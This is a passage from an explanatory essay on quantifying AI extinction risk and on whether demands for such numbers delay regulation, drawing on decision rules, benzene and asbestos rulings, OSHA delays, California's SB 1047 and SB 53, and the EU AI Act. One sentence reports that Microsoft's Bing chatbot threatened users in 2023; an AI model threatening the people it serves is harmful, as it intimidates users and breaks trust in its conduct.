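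This makes the strictest proposed limits very hard to meet. Stuart Russell would allow a chance of extinction of at most one in 100 million per year. Suppose a developer argues that its system cannot cause extinction, but the yearly risk would be 1 in 1,000 if that argument were flawed. To meet the limit, the chance of a flaw must be at most 1 in 100,000. The retraction figures suggest that the chance for published medical papers is at least 100 times higher.

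A second, independent argument can bring the developer well within Russell's limit. If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. But if the two arguments rely on the same benchmark or the same understanding of how the model works, a single error can undermine both.

Courts may also face this problem. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) discusses judges who have to assess experiments alleged to carry a very small chance of disaster, and mentions a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. A judge can't check the physics behind such a figure, but can ask how likely the people who produced it are to have made a mistake.

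A weakness of the formula is that someone has to guess how likely the argument is to be flawed and how high the risk would be if it were. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that no model can estimate the chance that it is itself wrong, so every complete estimate ends in a guess. Rough guesses are enough to show that "one in a billion" is not credible, but not that the true risk is high. Someone who assumes that the risk is large whenever an argument is flawed can make anything look alarming.

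### Choosing the best worst case

Some decision rules don't need an agreed probability. An invented example makes them easier to compare. A government is choosing among three policies for a new kind of AI, which may turn out to be safe or dangerous. The table gives society's gain or loss from each policy in each case, in trillions of dollars.

| Policy | AI is safe | AI is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
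| Release freely | +10 | −100 |
| Release with safeguards | +8 | −30 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 |

Tokson favours maximin, which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcomes are −100, −30 and 0, so maximin selects the ban. It would do so even if the AI had only a one-in-a-billion chance of being dangerous, because probabilities and forgone benefits don't affect the result. To avoid this, Tokson applies the rule only where the risk of catastrophe is "nontrivial". That restriction is sensible, but deciding which risks are trivial requires a rough estimate of probability, so the objection that the risk cannot be quantified applies here too.

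Maximin also depends on which worst cases the analyst has thought of. If a rival could build the AI without safeguards after the country bans it, the worst outcome of a ban is also −100, and maximin selects release with safeguards instead. If every policy could end in extinction, maximin gives no guidance.

Farber calls maximin a blunt tool and describes softer versions by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. The mildest requires regulators only to take unlikely catastrophes into account. A stronger one has them add a margin of safety, as people buy insurance, and set its size according to its cost.

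Farber prefers the weighted average of best and worst cases. With only two scenarios, as in the table, a weight of 0.2 on danger gives the same result as a 20% probability, and it selects release with safeguards. But the politician who picks the weight has to answer for it and cannot attribute it to an expert. The method fails if nobody can say what the worst case is, or if the parties disagree about how cautious to be as much as they disagreed about probability.

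### Using a range

A government that cannot agree on one probability may still find that most of the estimates under consideration lead to the same choice. In the table, free release has the highest expected value if the chance of danger is below 2.8%. Release with safeguards is best between 2.8% and 21%, and a ban is best above that. Someone who puts the chance at 5% and someone who puts it at 20% can therefore agree to require the safeguards.

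This no longer works when the range includes a dividing line, as it does in the tournament. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% favours free release, while the AI experts' median of 3% favours safeguards. The lines also move with the size of the loss. If the loss were ten times as large under both kinds of release, the lines would fall to about 0.3% and 2.6%. The typical superforecaster would then want safeguards and the typical AI expert would want a ban. People who disagree about p(doom) often also disagree about the value of what would be lost, so narrowing the range of probabilities may not be enough to make them agree on a decision.

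When many inputs are uncertain, Farber recommends robust decision making, a technique developed at RAND. Analysts run a computer model under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions and look for the conditions in which each policy does badly. They then revise the policy to cope with those conditions and run the model again. For example, a ban might do badly whenever other countries ignore it, so the next version would include a treaty. The resulting policy performs acceptably in most of the futures tested, though perhaps not best in any. The technique gives no protection against a harm missing from all the runs, so it does little to address Carpenter and colleagues' worry about events nobody can list.

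### Fixed requirements and bans

A regulator can also prescribe precautions directly, as aviation authorities do for software whose failure rate nobody can estimate. For AI, a law might require developers to protect their models from theft, report serious incidents and let outsiders test the models. Inspectors can check each requirement without knowing the probability of a catastrophe.

The drawback of fixed requirements is that nobody knows how much risk is left once a developer has complied. At worst, a developer can meet all of them and still release something dangerous, because the requirements cover the dangers that their writers foresaw. The software rules for the Boeing 737 MAX could not catch a mistake in what the software was supposed to do, and rules written for today's chatbots may miss what matters about systems that work for days without supervision.

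A ban avoids the question of which precautions are enough. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed one on superintelligence, according to Axios. A ban appeals most to people who think the risk is high and see no prospect of measuring it. But it fails if developers elsewhere carry on, or if officials cannot tell whether a given system falls under it. It also forgoes the benefits of the technology if the technology would have been safe. And unless the ban is permanent, somebody has to decide when to lift it. That requires judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so a temporary ban only postpones the need for a risk limit.

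### Measures worth taking at any plausible risk

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that do more good than harm even if the risk of extinction is negligible. Better protection of computer networks may be one such policy, since criminals attack networks with or without advanced AI. A government can adopt such policies while people still disagree about how likely extinction is.

These policies may be inadequate if the risk turns out to be high. The reader who challenged Narayanan and Kapoor asked whether policies should also be adequate in that case. A measure can pass a cost-benefit test and still leave too much risk. For example, a testing programme that lowers the chance of a catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point might pass, but if the chance was 10%, it would still be 9.9% afterwards.

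The mathematician Timothy Gowers reasons in this way about research in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). He is too uncertain to defend any particular estimate, but has agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. If mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, he writes, the expected number of lives saved would be more than eight million. Although this calculation doesn't include the total risk, the share of the risk that mathematicians would have to remove depends on it. A tenth of a percentage point is one part in 300 of a 30% risk, but more than a quarter of the superforecasters' 0.38%.

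## Whether claims of unquantifiable risk delay regulation

Opponents of AI rules sometimes argue that governments should wait until someone can measure the danger. Critics suspect that this argument mainly protects companies from regulation. To show that it delayed a particular rule, critics need evidence that the rule was ready, that a demand for better numbers stopped it, and that no other explanation is better. AI regulation is too new to provide many cases, but American regulators of chemicals and workplaces have faced the same demand for almost 50 years.

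### Benzene

Benzene is an industrial solvent and an ingredient of petrol. By 1977 studies had shown that heavy exposure causes leukaemia. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets American workplace limits, allowed 10 parts of benzene per million parts of air. In February 1978 it cut the limit to 1 part per million. Industry groups sued, and an appeals court struck down the new limit. The Supreme Court upheld that ruling in July 1980, in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*.

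In this case the regulator itself claimed that the risk could not be quantified. An industry witness had estimated that the stricter limit would prevent at most two cancer deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. OSHA rejected the estimate and said that the benefits could not be quantified precisely. It argued that because nobody had proved that any level of benzene was safe, the law required the lowest limit that industry could achieve. The Court disagreed, holding that OSHA first had to find that workers faced a significant risk under the existing limit, which OSHA had not tried to do.

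The Court required less than people often suppose. The lead opinion said the requirement was "not a mathematical straitjacket." OSHA did not need anything close to scientific certainty, and it could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. As examples, the opinion called a one-in-a-billion chance of death clearly insignificant and said a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance significant.

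OSHA could have shown a risk close to that level using the industry's own estimate. Two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers is a risk of 1 in 90,000 per worker per year, or 1 in 2,000 over a 45-year career, which is half the risk in the Court's example. OSHA might have won by accepting that estimate and explaining why 1 in 2,000 was too high.

OSHA did not reissue the limit of 1 part per million until September 1987. Nicholson and Landrigan (1989), in *Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay in the regulation*, estimated that benzene exposures above that level between 1978 and 1987 would eventually cause between 30 and 490 additional deaths from leukaemia. The range is wide because the three studies they used produced different estimates of how dangerous benzene is. At the rate the industry witness gave, there would have been about three cancer deaths in nine years, a tenth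 of the low end of their range.

The ruling doesn't explain the whole delay. According to GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by Congress's audit agency, OSHA formally began work on the new rule only in July 1983, three years after the ruling. It then finished in just over four years, well below its average. A president who had promised to reduce regulation took office in January 1981, which may explain the late start better than a lack of data. The evidence also improved. *Benzene and leukemia* (1987), a study published five months before the new rule, found that workers exposed to benzene died of leukaemia at 3.4 times the expected rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 6.4).

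### Asbestos

When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned most asbestos products in 1989, it had prepared a detailed assessment of the benefits and costs because the law required it to balance them, as Resources' *When Is a Life Too Costly to Save?* explains. The agency expected the ban to save between 148 and 202 lives at a cost of $450 million to $800 million, or $2 million to $5 million per life.

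The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the EPA's asbestos ban in October 1991 in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. The cost per life saved varied widely between products, which the average did not show. By the EPA's own figures, banning asbestos pipe, shingles and roof coatings would cost $200 million to $300 million and save about seven lives, or roughly $30 million to $40 million for each. The judges also found that the EPA had not properly considered measures milder than a ban. They accepted that unquantified benefits could decide a close case, but not that they could make up for a large gap between costs and quantified benefits.

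Legal scholars still disagree about the decision. Nakayama (1992) presented it as an example of how courts can prevent wasteful regulation. Rothschild (2024), who aims to debunk myths about the case, describes political delays and interference from the White House budget office (OMB) while the EPA was writing the rule.

The EPA did not ban asbestos again until March 2024, after Congress had rewritten the law in 2016. The new rule covers the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type that American companies still imported. The court's decision ended the first ban, but it didn't force the EPA to wait 33 years, because the agency could have returned with a narrower rule for the products that were cheapest to replace. It is unclear how many people died because of the delay. The EPA's estimate of 148 to 202 lives saved assumed that companies would keep selling asbestos products without a ban,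 but companies abandoned most of these products anyway, partly for fear of lawsuits.

The 2024 asbestos ban is still in force. The EPA considered rewriting it but dropped the plan in July 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Backs Off Plan to Revamp Chrysotile Asbestos Phase Out Rule* (2025). In *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2026), decided on 19 November, the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge to the ban. It ruled that neither the chemical companies, which thought the ban went too far, nor the unions and health groups, which thought it too weak, had shown a right to sue. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, calls it the first asbestos ban under this law to survive an appeal, and notes that asbestos from past uses remains unregulated.

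The judges never examined the evidence for the ban, so its survival doesn't mean that courts have become less demanding. Two months earlier, the same court had struck down the EPA's 2024 rule on methylene chloride, a solvent, partly because substantial evidence did not support it. The EPA had concluded in 2020 that the solvent posed an unreasonable risk to health in 47 of the 53 uses it examined (Bergeson 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review*).

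### How long workplace standards take

GAO examined 58 major safety and health standards that OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010. They took an average of seven years and nine months to develop and issue, with a range of 15 months to 19 years. OSHA officials partly blamed the benzene decision, which they said had in effect required medical and scientific certainty. The Court had said nearly the opposite, so OSHA seems to have demanded more certainty than the law required. Several experts told GAO that court defeats had created a culture of trying to make every standard withstand lawsuits, though agency officials denied this.

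GAO found that OSHA's health standards took less time than its safety standards, which suggests that the demand for numbers is not the main cause of delay. Since the benzene decision, OSHA has generally prepared a quantitative risk assessment for each health standard, such as a limit on a chemical. Safety standards cover dangers like falls and unguarded machines, whose victims are easy to count.

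| | Health standards | Safety standards |
|---|---|---|
| Number issued | 23 | 35 |
| Average time | 6 years 4 months | 8 years 6 months |
| Number with a timetable set by Congress or a court | 6 | 3 |
| Estimated average for the others | 6 years 11 months | 8 years 10 months |

The last row removes the nine standards that had an outside timetable. These took 55 months on average, and the estimate assumes this average held for both types. Timetables therefore explain only a small part of the difference. A weakness of the comparison is that it leaves out standards OSHA never finished. If the agency gave up on health hazards with poor data, the demand for numbers hindered regulation more than these averages show.

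OSHA's rule on construction scaffolds took 19 years, although falls from scaffolds are known to kill people. Testimony to the Senate HELP Committee describes a similar delay. Federal investigators had recommended a rule to prevent explosions of industrial dust, and OSHA was still working on one two years later when exploding sugar dust killed 14 workers at a refinery in Georgia. Three years after that, iron dust killed five more people in Tennessee.

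Officials and experts gave GAO several other reasons for the delays. OSHA must show that every affected industry can afford a standard and has the technology to meet it, which requires visits to workplaces whose owners can refuse entry. A survey of employers takes at least a year to develop and get approved, and consulting small businesses adds about eight months. Changing priorities also cause delays. In the late 1990s OSHA assigned nearly 50 people, instead of the usual five, to a rule on strain injuries, and other standards had to wait. Congress then cancelled the rule. GAO's director told senators that in some cases the auditors could not work out why a standard had taken so long, according to EHS Today's *GAO Chief*.

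In one case, the demand for numbers can be blamed for the loss of a rule that the agency wanted and had already completed. OSHA issued the rule in January 1989 after 15 months, the shortest time for any standard in GAO's sample. It set or updated exposure limits for more than 400 air pollutants at once. An appeals court struck it down in 1992 because OSHA had not shown that each substance posed a significant risk at its existing limit. Labor Department officials told GAO that the decision discouraged them from combining standards again. Most of the standards that OSHA adopted from industry in its first two years had not changed by 2012.

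Something similar happened in 1983, when OSHA issued an emergency limit on asbestos. Emergency limits last six months, and OSHA calculated that this one would prevent at least 80 eventual deaths. A court found the projection too uncertain to prove a grave danger over so short a period. Uncertainty was only part of the reason for its ruling, because the judges also thought OSHA could achieve much of the same benefit by enforcing its existing limit. As of 2012, OSHA had not issued another emergency standard.

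### Rules without complete numbers

American agencies also adopt many rules without putting a value on all their benefits. In an early review of its own work, the EPA found that only six of 15 cost-benefit analyses gave complete monetary estimates of net benefits. For many of the others, the scientific or economic data were inadequate or missing. The sample is small and old, but it suggests that incomplete estimates were normal even at an agency with many economists.

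How much an agency has to quantify depends largely on the law it works under. A year after the benzene case, the Supreme Court upheld OSHA's limit on cotton dust, which causes a disabling lung disease, although OSHA had not compared costs and benefits. The Court ruled that Congress had already weighed them when it wrote the law. OSHA still had to show a significant risk, and this requirement left some workers without protection. According to the Justice Department, medical experts agreed in the 1980s that the dust in cottonseed oil mills was more than a nuisance. But the Secretary of Labor found too little evidence that a lower limit in those mills would substantially reduce a significant risk.

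Between 1970 and 1990 the EPA had to identify dangerous air pollutants itself and justify a limit for each, and it regulated only seven. In 1990 Congress gave it a list of nearly 190 and told it to base the limits on the best pollution controls already in use. The EPA no longer had to prove that a listed pollutant was harmful before regulating it. By the mid-2000s it had issued standards for more than 170 types of industrial source. This is strong evidence that removing the need to prove risk can speed up regulation, though the deadlines Congress imposed at the same time probably helped too.

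### California's SB 1047

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down, and withhold any model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of mass casualties or comparable harm. The bill set no numerical threshold for unreasonable risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

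Opponents of the bill cited a lack of evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes an open letter to Newsom in which Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote that there was "little scientific evidence of harm" of this kind from advanced models. In his veto message, Newsom called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". After the bill passed but before the veto, Tokson defended it as a small step in the right direction and warned that waiting for precise estimates could delay restrictions until far too late.

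The bill was ready, and people demanded better evidence before it could become law, but it is much less clear that this demand stopped it. Lofgren's letter also warned of damage to American competitiveness. In his message, Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. His main complaint was that the bill singled out the largest models, when smaller ones used for sensitive decisions might be just as dangerous. No estimate of the probability of a catastrophe would have resolved that complaint.

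SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, helps to show which objections to SB 1047 mattered. Both bills single out models by the amount of computation used to train them. In the meantime, nobody had supplied a reliable probability of catastrophe, and no AI model had caused mass casualties. The largest change was in how much the law required of developers. SB 53 requires disclosure but, unlike SB 1047, doesn't tell developers to withhold a dangerous model. New York's RAISE Act likewise became law only after losing its ban on unreasonably risky models.

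The debate therefore seems to have delayed California's law by a year and removed its strictest duty. Doubts about the evidence may have contributed by making that duty harder to defend. But we would expect the same outcome if companies had simply fought hardest against the most expensive provision.

### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Casper and colleagues argue that a high standard of evidence for AI rules makes the evidence itself harder to get. Companies control much of the information and have little reason to publish what embarrasses them. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem without publishing a report on its causes. Lawyers also advise companies not to write dangers down, because the documents could help someone suing them. A government that waits for evidence before regulating may therefore be waiting for evidence that companies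 will produce only if the law requires it.

Casper and colleagues base their solution on a distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, and process rules, which govern how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that poor evidence can justify postponing a ban, but they consider it a reason to require disclosure sooner. They list 15 measures that would produce evidence, including registering models with the government, outside risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the EU had nine of these fully in place in February 2025, and the United States and Britain had one each.

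Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence with the tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped the company play down the dangers of smoking, later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". To show the similarity, Casper and colleagues print a cancer doctor's statement to Congress about tobacco, a passage from Lofgren's letter and an argument against climate action, and invite readers to guess which is which.

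The claim that AI risk cannot be quantified resembles what tobacco companies said about smoking, but the resemblance is weaker evidence of a delaying tactic than it seems, because people who sincerely lack evidence use much the same words as people who are hiding it. Tobacco companies denied a danger that researchers had already measured in thousands of smokers, whereas nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes. The comparison is a reason to check who is speaking and what they stand to lose, but readers still have to judge the argument itself.

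One of the papers Casper and colleagues criticise is *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), by Bommasani and 16 co-authors. They point out that five of the 17 had ties to companies that AI regulation might affect, and that the article did not list these ties. The organisers later added a general note that some authors had unlisted affiliations. The two sides' positions are closer than their titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues ask for strong evidence only before "highly committal policy", and also call for incident reporting and a registry. In a 2025 article in *Science*, Bommasani and many of the same researchers wrote that policy should both respond to evidence and speed up its production.

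Casper and colleagues list other sceptics who go further. Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz argues that governments should keep existing rules until they understand what risks AI adds to those of other computer systems. Jacob Helberg, an adviser at Stanford, said there had been no "massive evidence" of discrimination by AI. Researchers can measure discrimination by comparing an AI system's decisions about similar people, so a demand for evidence of it is easier to meet and to test.

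Casper and colleagues are least convincing when they treat the costs of process rules as negligible. For large developers, the costs are probably small compared with the harm at stake, as the earlier break-even calculation for laws like SB 53 suggests. But process rules can lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the new information persuaded lawmakers, which is how evidence-based policy should work. That is a good reply to opponents who want better evidence, but it won't satisfy those who want to avoid regulation altogether.

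### Europe's postponement

The EU's AI Act was due to impose its duties on high-risk systems, such as hiring software, in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these duties until technical standards were ready, or until December 2027 at the latest (August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices). The standards explain in detail how a company can meet the Act's general requirements on accuracy, risk management and similar matters, and the organisations writing them had missed their deadlines. Many member states had also been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the Act.

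The Commission's problem was the lack of a standard, because companies had a duty but no agreed method of showing that they had met it. It did not argue that nobody could estimate the harm from biased hiring software. A regulator could face the same kind of delay if it adopts a numerical limit on risk before there is an agreed way to estimate that risk.

The timing of the Act's duties is also evidence against the idea that uncertainty about risk delays regulation. The duties for general-purpose models, including models that might contribute to a catastrophe, began to apply on schedule in August 2025. The Commission proposed postponing the duties for hiring, lending and medical devices, where researchers can count errors. If doubts about quantification had driven that decision, the Commission would more likely have proposed postponing the duties for general-purpose models.

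The unfinished standards gave the Commission a practical reason to delay, but it may have had political reasons too. European companies had asked for a pause, the American government had criticised EU technology rules, and the Commission wanted to make European industry more competitive.

### Acting without a published limit

Governments have also acted against AI systems without stating how much risk is too much. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that called for a voluntary arrangement giving the government early access to leading models, and said that it created no licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An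 October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the result a licensing system in practice.

The government did this without a published risk limit, so a lack of numbers doesn't prevent officials from acting. But without one, Anthropic could not have known beforehand what would trigger a withdrawal, and outsiders cannot judge whether the models were safer in July than in June, or whether officials would treat a competitor the same way. Officials have much more freedom under export controls than OSHA has, because courts usually defer to the government on national security. The demand for numbers therefore constrains regulators most where a law lets companies challenge a rule in court and requires the regulator to justify it with evidence.

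### Lobbying, China and the states

Industry lobbying is a strong rival explanation for delays in AI regulation. In August 2025, investors and AI executives launched Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million to spend against politicians who favour strict rules. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's assembly. Companies have a financial reason to oppose costly rules, whether or not anyone can estimate the probability of a disaster.

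Competition with China gives politicians another reason to wait. They can accept that AI is dangerous and still oppose a rule because they fear a rival will build the same system first. A higher estimate of the risk might not change their minds, since they could take it as a reason for their own country to control the technology.

American lawmakers also disagree about who should regulate AI. In 2025 some members of Congress tried to impose a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Supporters of federal control mostly argued that 50 different sets of rules would burden companies and slow the country down. That argument applies whether or not the harm a law addresses has been measured well.

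These explanations don't exclude each other. A company that opposes a bill because of its cost may argue in public that the evidence is weak, since this sounds better than an appeal to its profits. Asking opponents what evidence would change their position is one way to find out how much the argument matters. If a legislator would support a ban on releasing models that exceed a stated probability of disaster, the lack of an estimate is a real obstacle. But an estimate would not have saved the bill if, once it was available, the legislator would object to the cost or to the effect on competition with China.

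### The opposite danger

People who want quantitative standards can cause delays too. If a law forbids regulators to act until they have estimated a risk, opponents can challenge every assumption behind the estimate, as they did with the 400 air pollutants. For AI, they could challenge the assumed number of attackers, the choice of benchmark and the experts' judgement. A requirement to estimate risk is much less likely to hold up a rule if the developer has to produce the estimate before releasing a model, because any delay then postpones the developer's own release.

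Poor numbers can also make a dangerous product look acceptable. Anyone who believed the industry witness's estimate of two deaths every six years might have left the old benzene limit in place. Boeing's misjudgement of how pilots would react made the 737 MAX look acceptable, and a developer's risk estimate could do the same for an AI model. Suppose the law lets a developer release a model if the developer estimates that the yearly chance of a stated catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000. The developer's estimate is 1 in 100,000, but it could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction. The model passes, although the true chance could be as high as 1 in 1,000.

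Bad numbers can also support unnecessary rules. In 1977 OSHA based an emergency benzene limit partly on a report that greatly understated how much benzene the workers who developed leukaemia had breathed. OSHA later conceded that the report did not show what the agency had claimed about low exposures. The cost of its permanent rule also varied widely between industries. OSHA's figures implied initial spending of $1,390 for each protected worker in rubber factories and $82,000 for each of 300 workers in petroleum refining. An agency that refuses to estimate benefits cannot tell whether the same money would save more lives elsewhere.

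The benzene opinion suggested a way for OSHA to act before it had good numbers. The agency could set a limit that the evidence supported and require employers to monitor the air and test workers' health at exposures below the limit. If the tests revealed harm, OSHA would have the evidence to tighten the limit. Casper and colleagues' process rules would do much the same for AI. The approach works best for harms with early signs. Blood tests can detect the effects of benzene before a worker suffers permanent damage, and incident reports can reveal a rise in AI-assisted fraud. If a catastrophe happened without smaller incidents first, monitoring would produce the evidence too late.
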